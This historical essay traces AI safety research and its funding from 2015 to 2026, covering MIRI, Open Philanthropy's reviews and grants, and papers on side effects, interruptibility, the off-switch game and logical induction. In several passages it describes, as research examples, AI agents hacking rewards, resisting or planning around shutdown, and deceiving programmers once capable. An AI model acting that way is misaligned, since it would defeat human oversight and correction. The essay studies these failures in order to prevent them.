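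"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it often makes the discussion needlessly speculative. Its main example is an office-cleaning robot that learns by trial and error, receiving a reward when it does well.

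The robot might cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its reward depends only on cleaning, so it loses nothing by breaking things, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings more than the task requires, but a simple penalty would also make it try to stop other people from changing things.

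A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can hack its reward by shutting off its camera or covering the mess. This is a practical version of the worry that led Soares and Fallenstein to reject observed reward as a measure of how well an agent performs.

*Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Checking with the owner each time would take too long, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a limited number of checks.

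Safe exploration is the problem of learning by experiment without taking dangerous actions. A robot that learns this way will try new ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, even to learn that this is dangerous.

Under distributional shift, habits that are harmless in one setting, such as an office, may be dangerous in another, such as a factory. Dietterich and Liang had proposed to study robustness to such changes in context.

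"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traced its five problems to three causes. Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer has specified the wrong goal. Oversight is a problem when the designer can specify the right goal but cannot often check whether the system is meeting it. The remaining two problems can arise even with the right goal, because the system learns from too little experience or from the wrong kind.

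"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes experiments for each problem that a graduate student could run. To study side effects, a researcher could give a program a simple job, such as moving a block, in a simulated room full of vases it has not been told to avoid, then change the room and see whether the program is still careful. To study oversight, the researcher could give the program its reward on only a small fraction of attempts but score it on all of them. Other people can repeat these tests and compare results, but they had no such way to check whether a theorem had made the designers of a future AI less confused.

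*Concrete Problems* reopens the 2013 disagreement over whether outsiders can start from a plain description of a problem. Amodei and Steinhardt had thought they could, and Yudkowsky had disagreed. The paper is mostly plain description, and machine-learning researchers took it up widely. That does not settle the disagreement, because its problems were easier to describe plainly than MIRI's, and it came from people with the standing in machine learning that MIRI lacked. But writing it had required no new results. Much of it could have appeared in 2014, and FLI had already funded work on at least three of its five problems, including a project by Daniel Weld of the University of Washington on planning programs that cannot tell good side effects from bad ones.

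More money before 2015 might have produced a paper like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sooner, though its authors were mostly young and several had only recently moved into machine learning or its safety. Donors could have paid Steinhardt, already a critic of MIRI's agenda, to write up his ideas in 2014. It is less clear that the same text would have found readers then, because deep learning advanced quickly over the next two years and the 2015 open letter made the subject more respectable.

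### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

A few weeks before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI announced its own research programme on machine learning. Jessica Taylor led it with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The three were about half of MIRI's research team and planned to give the programme most of their time for at least a year. They assumed that advanced AI might arrive within a couple of decades, built with methods much like existing ones. The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed in July, with Yudkowsky as a co-author.

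*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists eight problems, about half of which closely match problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Taylor and her colleagues wanted a system to notice when its training data left a question open, to limit its effects on the world, and to help its supervisors judge what it has done. In their example of the last problem, a system is rewarded for making original art, but its supervisor does not know every existing picture and so cannot tell whether the system has copied one.

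Mild optimisation shows how the programme kept MIRI's habits. A system told to maximise something will search for extreme plans, where a small mistake in the goal does the most harm. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, starts from a reference set of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the best 1%. No action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the reference set, so if one plausible action in a million would be a catastrophe, the risk is at most one in 10,000, whatever the goal is. A system that always took the top-ranked action might choose the catastrophe every time. The guarantee depends on having a safe reference set and covers only one choice, so the risk grows when a system makes many.

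This is a theorem about learning systems, not an experiment on one. Most of MIRI's programme was similarly theoretical, so it falls between agent foundations and machine-learning safety as defined here. The programme shows that MIRI's leaders did not treat deep learning as irrelevant, and that some staff were ready to change direction once the evidence seemed to call for it. But Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017, Critch went on leave to work at Berkeley, and MIRI suspended the programme.

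MIRI also brought the two communities together in person by hosting a series of talks on robust and beneficial AI in Berkeley in the summer of 2016, in collaboration with FHI. The speakers included FLI grantees whose work had little to do with MIRI's: Steunebrink on self-improving systems, Francesca Rossi on machines that combine moral preferences, and Michael Wellman on automated trading. Dietterich and his colleague Alan Fern joined a two-day workshop on making systems transparent.

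### FHI and DeepMind on interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which presents a result on interrupting learning algorithms, gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go out and fetch more for a larger reward. It often rains, and then someone has to stop the robot and carry it inside. The robot may learn from this that going out is less rewarding than it really is, and stay indoors. The interruptions, meant only to keep the robot dry, would then have changed its preferences.

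Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose stepping outside earns nothing, fetching a box from there is worth 10, being interrupted by someone leaves the robot with 0, and sorting indoors is worth 6. The algorithm Sarsa values a step by what the robot actually did next. If it rains half the time, Sarsa learns that stepping outside is worth about 5, so the robot sorts boxes indoors. Q-learning, another algorithm, values a step by the best thing the robot could have done next. It learns that stepping outside is worth 10, however often people interrupt, so the robot keeps preferring to work outside.

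Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proofs hold only if the interruptions leave the robot free enough to keep trying every option. They do not cover a more capable agent that understands what the button does and plans around it, or that builds a successor without one. The result covers a much easier case than MIRI's shutdown problem, but it applies to algorithms that people were already using.

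The paper also makes it harder to treat the two institutes as a single group. Armstrong had proposed utility indifference for MIRI's idealised agents, and he then applied a similar idea to programs that learn, working with Orseau, who was at a machine-learning laboratory. He did not need a new donor or employer to do this.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky had advised donors in 2012 not to support MIRI, partly because he thought that ordinary software design might make its theory unnecessary. He explained how his views had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a September 2016 post on Open Philanthropy's blog. He had originally assumed that AI specialists had strong reasons for not worrying and didn't bother to argue with people who were worried. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason. He dropped this assumption about specialists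 as he got to know people in AI and machine learning. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and reports from the Puerto Rico conference also influenced him. That May, he had written that there was at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years.

Another of the three issues on which Karnofsky had changed his mind was the effective altruism community, whose people and ideas he had come to value more highly. A sceptic could say, with some justification, that the network had won over its most careful critic through friendship. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano. But the two men had not persuaded him of MIRI's agenda, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers was largely unfavourable. He took the danger from AI more seriously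 than before, but his view of MIRI's theoretical work had changed little. His social ties to machine-learning researchers probably pushed his giving away from agent foundations.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, which hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, about ten times Russell's FLI grant and more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI for that year.

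The FLI round had helped prepare the way. Two of Russell's partners at other universities, Bart Selman of Cornell and Wellman of Michigan, were also FLI grantees, although their grants were for forecasting and for the stability of financial markets. Open Philanthropy was now funding machine-learning researchers as MIRI's donors had funded Yudkowsky, by choosing a person whose judgment it trusted and paying for several years of work. It didn't hold an open call, but by then Russell was a well-known academic who had been through one, and the centre could train doctoral students whom a laboratory or university would later hire.

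The centre's research still included mathematical work. That November, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published *The Off-Switch Game*, which analyses a version of MIRI's shutdown problem. Their robot is uncertain about what its owner wants. It is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead proposes the action and waits, and the owner knows which case holds, she will let it proceed when the action is good and switch it off otherwise, which is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, unlike Armstrong's indifferent agent.

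The robot has less reason to let itself be switched off if its owner makes mistakes. In this example, once she chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting without her. The reason also disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants. Ryan Carey argued in a 2017 paper for MIRI that if programmers made an error in describing the owner's possible goals, the robot could become certain of the wrong goal and not let itself be switched off.

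## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, 2016–2017

Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to support MIRI the same summer it funded Russell's centre. Its staff had talked to MIRI for years without finding a good way to judge the institute's mathematics, and few academics had the background to do so. So Open Philanthropy organised a formal review in which other people assessed work that MIRI had chosen.

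### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. All five belonged to HRAD, the core of the agent foundations agenda. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with systems that reason about their own reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more researchers like them. This also kept out older papers that MIRI might have written with Christiano, who was one of the reviewers.

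Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, though it found only one outsider to assess the most specialised paper. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so its researchers presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano.

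Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the outsiders and the advisers different questions, according to an email reproduced in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outsiders would judge the reasoning in the papers, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and whether the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers would judge whether more results like these would reduce the danger from AI.

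Meanwhile Dewey spent about 100 hours studying how the agenda might make advanced AI safer, partly through many conversations with MIRI's staff. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The review lacked an important control. The reviewers did not also receive a matching set of papers on machine-learning safety, so the advisers had to compare MIRI's work with their general impression of other research. The reviewers also knew whose work they were reading. However, MIRI wrote down its forecasts of the outcome beforehand, which few grant applicants do.

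### What the reviewers thought

Three of the papers had already appeared, and their reviews are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was the best received. One adviser explained its subject using the example of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version of itself, the system must establish that the new version and every later one will protect the file. Fallenstein and Kumar added to an existing proof-checking program a way of reasoning about a chain of such versions, of any length the user chooses.

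The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. The two advisers were less enthusiastic. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, such as the proposals sent to FLI. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI paper they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research, because future systems would probably rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped.

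The other two papers were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One outsider's example was the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A sensible person would say there is about a one in ten chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1. In "Inductive Coherence", MIRI's researchers described an algorithm whose probabilities for such statements improve the longer it runs and respect certain logical relations between the statements. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about a forecaster who learns the right answers late, as happens when they come from long calculations.

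Several reviewers complained that these guarantees concern only what happens eventually. The first algorithm is extremely slow, and someone who has to decide soon cannot tell how far its current estimate is from its final one. An adviser contrasted this with research on Q-learning, the learning algorithm that Orseau and Armstrong had also studied. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its situation is, and researchers had recently found a correction that improved the performance of systems built on deep networks. The adviser wanted more research like this, which starts from a fault in a system that people use.

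"Asymptotic Convergence" did worst. One outsider found gaps in its main proof but suspected it could be repaired. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The adviser who reviewed it described a more basic difference. MIRI wanted to ensure that a system's range of hypotheses includes the truth, while the adviser assumed designers would get this wrong and wanted systems that cope with the mistake. The adviser still thought it worthwhile for somebody to explore MIRI's approach.

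From the reviews, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. The reviewers thought the work was nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. The advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would be much faster. They also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to making AI safe, although some thought it could help.

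The comparison with a student looks very bad for MIRI given its spending of $1.65 million in 2015, but MIRI had produced other work in those 18 months, and the selection favoured its least experienced researchers. The comparison also measures only the quantity of competent work, not whether anyone else would have done it. One outside reviewer knew of nobody doing anything quite like "Inductive Coherence".

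### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff thought any amount from zero up to that was defensible. They settled on $500,000 for one year, close to what they expected to give strong, but not the strongest, academic researchers in the field. They chose the sum partly to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

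Few of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI had to do with MIRI's papers. Staff were unsure of their unfavourable verdict on the research, because hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge it. If they were wrong, MIRI was less likely than other groups to find conventional funders. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and staff wanted someone in the field to focus on how those approaches could fail. They hoped that MIRI's new machine-learning programme would produce better work.

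Some of the money was for work MIRI had already done. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did, and Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped start other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Its senior staff had put a great deal of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it fair to pay for that.

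Another reason for the grant was that MIRI shared the values of effective altruism. Unknown logicians with the same five results would probably have received much less, because they could not have counted on shared values or on credit for what MIRI did in 2001. The network did not soften the reviews, but it helped MIRI get its largest grant up to then even though the reviews were unfavourable.

Open Philanthropy also listed reservations. Only one of MIRI's researchers, Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning, and the staff thought MIRI's manner had put some AI researchers off the subject. They told MIRI they were likely to renew the grant after a year, but not after two or three unless the case for its research became stronger.

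The grant may have increased MIRI's budget by less than its full amount. MIRI's autumn appeal that year raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its $750,000 target, and some regular donors gave less than usual. They may have read the review or assumed that Open Philanthropy would now cover the costs. Donations in November and December made up the shortfall.

### MIRI's forecasts and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, how he expected them to turn out. Soares estimated the probability that each paper would get a good, middling or bad reception. The table shows his probability of a good reception for each paper beside the outside reviewers' later opinions.

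| Paper | Good, from outsiders | Good, from advisers, as progress on MIRI's agenda | Good, from advisers, as a help with AI risk | What the outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 45% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | slightly under 45% | about 20% | Unfavourable |
| Kosoy's draft on estimating the results of hard calculations | 25% | about 45% | about 20% | Very mixed |
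| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 50% | 15% | Favourable |

Most of the reviews went roughly as Soares had predicted. His clearest mistake was about the paper outside reviewers liked most, which he had expected them to find baffling. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer said the paper's proof did not establish the result, and Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax. Taylor then published clarifications.

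Soares thought that another MIRI result, on how agents can learn to predict one another, had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders. Open Philanthropy left it out of the review because it did not meet other criteria. The review therefore probably understated how well MIRI could do by academic standards, though perhaps not by much, since MIRI's researchers had few papers to choose from.

MIRI (2016) publicly accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable, but argued that the two weaker papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares had expected a cool reception whether or not the work was good, so by his account the reception was weak evidence. But a group whose work was poor could have made the same forecast, so a donor needs some other sign that would appear only if the work were good.

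In an email written before the review, which Soares reproduces, Yudkowsky argued that progress mostly meant stating problems so clearly that people could see they were unsolved. His example was Armstrong's first proposal for an agent indifferent to its off switch, which failed but would teach anyone who read it not to build a naive version. He thought that ideas engineers could eventually use would probably look simple, and that reviewers would believe they could have thought of them. He took a difficult-looking result from MIRI as a sign that its researchers were still confused. On this view, reviewers should not measure progress by difficulty.

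This has some merit, since the early ideas in a field often look obvious once somebody has stated them. But Open Philanthropy had anticipated the problem and asked people who cared about AI risk to judge the ideas' value as well as their difficulty, and they were sceptical about both.

In his reply to the reviewers, Soares said that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be built on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it and because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. When asked why MIRI did not accept easier ways around the problems of self-reference, he said the researchers did not plan to run the agents they studied. They imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles that would remain even then.

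Soares thought that most of his disagreement with the advisers came from two questions. He was more pessimistic about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. The second question matters because, if companies were going to build advanced AI from neural networks whatever the theorists did, a theory suited to a different design would probably arrive too late to be useful. Soares agreed that correcting faults like the one in Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine-learning researchers to do this without MIRI.

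### Logical induction

Soares had seen "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as parts of one result. The first paper's method lets a reasoner respect logical relations between statements, for example by never giving two incompatible statements probabilities that add up to more than 1. The second paper's method lets it learn from patterns, such as how often a given digit appears in π. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted. In trying to reconcile them, Scott Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen arrived at logical induction, which they published soon after the grant.

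"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell tickets at the current prices while new proofs steadily settle more of them.

Suppose a market trades two tickets on a digit of π that nobody has calculated yet. One pays $1 if the digit is 7, the other pays $1 if it is 3, and each is priced at 60 cents. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because the digit cannot be both, so the trader is certain to gain at least 20 cents. The trader only needs to know that the two statements exclude each other, not any digits of π.

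Suppose the market charges 20 cents for the ticket on a 7 for each of a long series of uncalculated digits. Another trader has noticed that about a tenth of the known digits are 7s. It sells a few tickets at a time, waits for the results and sells some more. Over 1,000 digits it collects $200 and pays out about $100. The trader cannot be sure about any single digit, but it will keep making money until the price falls to about 10 cents.

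A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This applies to every trader whose strategy a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The trader that spots contradictions is one of these, so in the long run the prices must be consistent with logic. The prices must also reflect patterns, or the trader that counts digits could make unlimited profits. Each requirement had previously needed its own method, but both follow from this one condition.

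Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and calculates what they would buy and sell at any set of prices. It chooses prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

Soares also counted logical induction as progress on the paradoxes of self-reference that had troubled MIRI's earlier work. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantee still concerns the long run. On any given day some prices may be absurd, because the traders who would correct them have not yet had time to profit. The advisers' main complaint about "Inductive Coherence", that a real system has to act after limited thought, therefore applies to logical induction too. The theory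 had improved, though, and now dealt with several separate puzzles at once.

### Dewey's credences

In 2017 Dewey published the fuller explanation that Open Philanthropy had promised with its first grant. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for HRAD, but the results neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture MIRI's views well. He instead gave a short version of the agenda's own argument, that designers without a satisfying theory will make many mistakes and even a small one may be catastrophic. Five years later, Rice and Manheim noted that supporters of HRAD sometimes did not specify which argument they were making.

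Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in an advanced system would be disastrous, and that people might be unable to intervene afterwards. But he had doubts about whether HRAD would solve these problems, and he put rough numbers on those doubts.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD's formal descriptions will apply to advanced AI systems | perhaps 25% |
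| Mature HRAD would significantly help if people did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| Other research, especially on learning from people, is more promising | perhaps 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, allowing for that other research | about 10% |

He thought only the last figure mattered for decisions. None of the figures came from a formula, and he expected some of his reasoning to turn out wrong.

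His first doubt was whether the work could be applied, because he could not find a case in which anyone had used a complete formal description of an ideal reasoner to explain, predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. If HRAD was going to help with advanced systems, he expected early versions to help with existing ones, especially if the two kinds of system were similar. A practical system could only approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that Hutter's ideal agent inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite unlike the systems of 2017.

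He lowered the figure further because AI researchers lacked enthusiasm for HRAD. He gave most weight to the technical advisers, whom he considered among the outsiders best qualified to judge. In HRAD's favour, MIRI's staff had thought carefully about AI risk for years, and he thought it would be a mistake to give their view a credence as low as 1%.

### Learning from people

Dewey's alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Ordinary machine learning trains a system to achieve some result, and the system's way of reasoning emerges as a by-product. Dewey wanted researchers to train the reasoning itself, either by having the system imitate how people think through a problem or by having people approve or reject its steps. Such a system could reach a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

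This can work even if the system understands human values imperfectly. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to cut their spending. The assistant may badly misjudge how much their annual holiday means to them, but even a crude picture of people is enough for it to know that they would not approve of it selling their house without asking. If it gets that much right, it will ask before doing anything drastic, and by asking it will find out about the holiday. Christiano argued that many imperfect starting points lead to acceptable behaviour in this way, so designers need only get close to the right answer.

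Dewey added that a system could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and consult people more. He also thought the approach would be more robust than formal theory, because with HRAD researchers must notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system, whereas a system that has learned from people can draw on their common sense and habits of checking.

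If researchers turned out to need a deeper theory, Dewey expected less powerful systems to fail in ways that showed it. But he acknowledged that a system might behave well until it was capable enough to gain from behaving badly, in which case there would be no early failures to warn researchers. It might also be much harder to make a superhuman system safe with learned rules of reasoning than with formal ones, and hardly anybody had studied the question.

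Part of this forecast has held up well. Dewey said he would be very surprised if learning from people did not apply to early advanced AI, and companies later trained their language models on human ratings. His larger claim, that such training could make much more capable systems safe, is still unsettled.

### What Soares answered

Soares called Dewey's account of the basic case a decent summary and corrected it on several points. He was concerned about choices that look minor early in a project but are very hard to undo later, and did not think that every small error would lead to disaster. The designers of the C programming language made such a choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that mishandle the marker can run past the end of the text, and this was still a major source of security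 flaws decades later.

He also did not expect a serious flaw in an advanced AI to cause a catastrophe in most cases. He thought the most likely outcome was that the system would not work, and the next most likely was that its developers would see that it was unsafe but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. He thought theory might prevent the second outcome, because a good understanding of how a system pursues its objectives would be hard to put together late in development.

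Dewey had argued that theories of ideal agents had rarely been useful. Soares replied that Hutter's agent was a poor test of this, because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used and so added little for anyone who knew the parts. He considered ordinary probability theory a better precedent, since it had helped researchers design and understand learning systems, and he thought a good theory of logical uncertainty could play a similar role.

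Dewey and Soares came closest to the root of their disagreement when Dewey asked which failures HRAD would prevent. Soares had written that MIRI often concentrated on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, but he had also explained that MIRI did not study logical uncertainty to prevent any particular failure. Dewey found the two statements hard to reconcile. Soares then listed some of the failures he had in mind, such as a system whose goal matches its designers' wishes while it is weak but departs from them when it becomes powerful, or one that benefits from misleading its programmers. MIRI meant the theory to help with all of these in a general way, without matching each research problem to a particular failure.

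This position is consistent, and much of basic science has worked this way. But a funder has little to check, because no single failure would show whether the theory had helped. Soares admitted that he had made the review harder by trying, early on, to answer Dewey's questions about specific failures instead of saying that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through, a summary by Dewey showed that the two had misunderstood each other on many points, so some of the 100 hours went to clearing this up. Dewey's final figures may therefore reflect how well MIRI explained its ideas as well as how good they were.

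### Why one review led to $3.75 million

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had planned, granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and not far below the full funding Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field of machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them highly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants since then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

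On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but the new review changed its view of the chance that MIRI's unusual research would turn out to be extremely valuable. This could justify the money. Suppose, as an invented example, that MIRI's programme would be worth 20 times as much as an ordinary safety grant of the same size if it succeeded, and nothing if it failed. It would then be the better use of the money if its chance of success was above 5%. A review that raised the chance from 2% to 8% would reverse the decision, even though the programme would still probably fail.

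The weakness of this reasoning is that a funder who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast. If each of 12 competent reviewers had a 5% chance of being excited by worthless work, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was. Open Philanthropy had consulted 12 people in 2016, counting its advisers, though 11 of them had not reviewed logical induction. It did not name the new reviewer, so outsiders could not weigh the opinion independently. It said it would not normally make a comparable grant for this reason alone, and pointed again to MIRI's long history in the field, its distinctive perspective and its shared values.

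Dewey's published figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the grant unless one accepts this kind of bet. That year he was ambivalent about funding more HRAD research and thought other safety work did more to bring new people into the field. But he pointed out that a lack of money was holding MIRI back, whereas most other technical safety work also took up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money and few staff, so this was a practical argument for funding MIRI.

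### How independent were the reviewers?

The verdict on relevance matters most for the question of tilt, because it concerns whether agent foundations deserved its share of the field's money. That verdict came from the four advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff rather than the outside academics, and the advisers and staff all already moved in the same circles as MIRI.

Those ties did not all push the advisers toward the same view of MIRI. Amodei and Steinhardt had thought its strategy mistaken since at least 2013, so they already had doubts before the 2016 review. In its reply, MIRI noted that all four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had just set out a different agenda. This does not make their judgment wrong, since people tend to work on approaches they find promising. But their choice of agenda and their verdict on MIRI's came from the same beliefs, so the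 two do not count as separate evidence.

Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's research. It suggested that he might understand the problem better because he had thought about it the longest. His past work with MIRI could also explain his optimism. However, he was the main source of the approach that Dewey preferred to HRAD, which gave him a reason to be less optimistic. Nobody can separate these influences without knowing how he would have judged the same papers if strangers had written them.

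The outsiders had no known stake in either agenda, so their reviews are a partial check on the advisers' judgments. They were about as critical as the advisers of the two probability papers, and the outsider who reviewed the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was more favorable than either adviser. If friendship had protected MIRI, we would expect the advisers to be more favorable than the outsiders. But the two groups were answering different questions, so a paper could fairly rate high on skill and low on relevance.

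The outsiders could not check an assumption that the advisers and staff shared, that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning. Open Philanthropy called this an intuition. Anyone who holds it will give a lower rating to a theory that applies to no existing system, however good the mathematics. A stricter test would have used experts who had thought hard about AI risk and belonged neither to MIRI's circle nor to that of its critics, but very few such people existed in 2016. The researcher who reviewed logical induction in 2017 may have come closest, and disagreed with most of the advisers.

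## How far and how fast the balance shifted, 2015–2026

The 2017 grant increased MIRI's budget while MIRI's share of the field's spending was falling. Both trends continued for years, so whether funders moved away from agent foundations depends on whether one looks at MIRI's budget or its share. MIRI's spending is easy to follow in its tax returns, but estimates of the field's total are all based on different things.

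### MIRI's share of the money

In the table, MIRI's spending comes from filings that ProPublica collects and, for 2025, from MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which its auditors signed in July 2026. The field totals up to 2017 are Farquhar's, from AI Impacts, and the later ones are rough sums of grants.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Field total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | $1.75 million | 54% |
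| 2015 | $1.65 million | $3.28 million | 50% |
| 2016 | $1.76 million | $6.56 million | 27% |
| 2017 | $2.12 million | $10.5 million (forecast) | 20% |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | no estimate | |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | about $40 million | 15% |
| 2020 | $7.72 million | $10 million to $50 million | 15% to 77% |
| 2021 | $6.81 million | no estimate | |
| 2022 | $5.33 million | no estimate | |
| 2023 | $6.88 million | $80 million to $123 million | 6% to 9% |
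| 2024 | $6.51 million | no estimate | |
| 2025 | $7.66 million | no estimate | |

Farquhar estimated how much organisations, including companies, spent each year. He made his 2017 forecast in February of that year and called it a very loose guess. The 2019 total covers only money from the effective altruism movement, mostly Open Philanthropy's grants. The guesses for 2020 are too far apart to be useful. The lower figure for 2023 adds up the grants of three funders, and the higher one also includes guesses of about $32 million for safety teams at four companies and $11 million for university research.

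Totals based on grants also count each grant in the year a funder awards it, so the $11 million that Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre in 2021 for five years of work would inflate that year's total and shrink the next four. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but no plausible error can explain the overall fall in MIRI's share. MIRI could have kept half of the total in 2023 only if the entire field had spent less than $14 million, and Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million that year.

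The shares are upper limits for MIRI's agent foundations work, because MIRI always did other work too. They leave out agent foundations research elsewhere, but there was very little of it in the early years. Kumar's FLI award, the only one for agent foundations outside MIRI, was about $37,000.

### Did the shift come after 2016?

The sharpest change in the table came in 2016, when MIRI's share fell by 23 points, compared with only seven the year after. This was before the years in which Open Philanthropy's grants grew and companies built up their safety teams.

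In 2016 MIRI's spending rose by $112,000 while the field's rose by $3.28 million, so MIRI accounted for about 3% of the growth, down from nearly half the year before. Most of the new money came from the FLI competition. Farquhar assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, they spent about $2.5 million of FLI's $6.7 million in 2016, equal to three quarters of the field's growth.

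The change comes even earlier if we date the FLI grants to July 2015, when FLI awarded them. Counting the full $6.7 million in that year would cut MIRI's share of the 2015 total from 50% to 17%. By either method, Musk's gift ended MIRI's dominance of the field's budget before Open Philanthropy made its largest grants.

Agent foundations may have lost more ground in 2016 than MIRI's share suggests. Three of MIRI's seven researchers planned to spend most of their time on its new machine-learning agenda. If MIRI's costs were split by the number of researchers on each agenda, agent foundations received about $1 million that year, which was 15% of the field's total and less than it received in 2015. This is a low estimate, since MIRI announced the agenda only in May. The dip was brief because the machine-learning programme ended in 2017.

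At the start of 2017, MIRI still had the largest technical safety group, and Farquhar described its agenda as the largest coherent research project. More than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by then, but most were small. Farquhar urged the field to train more people to lead work on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Where the new money went

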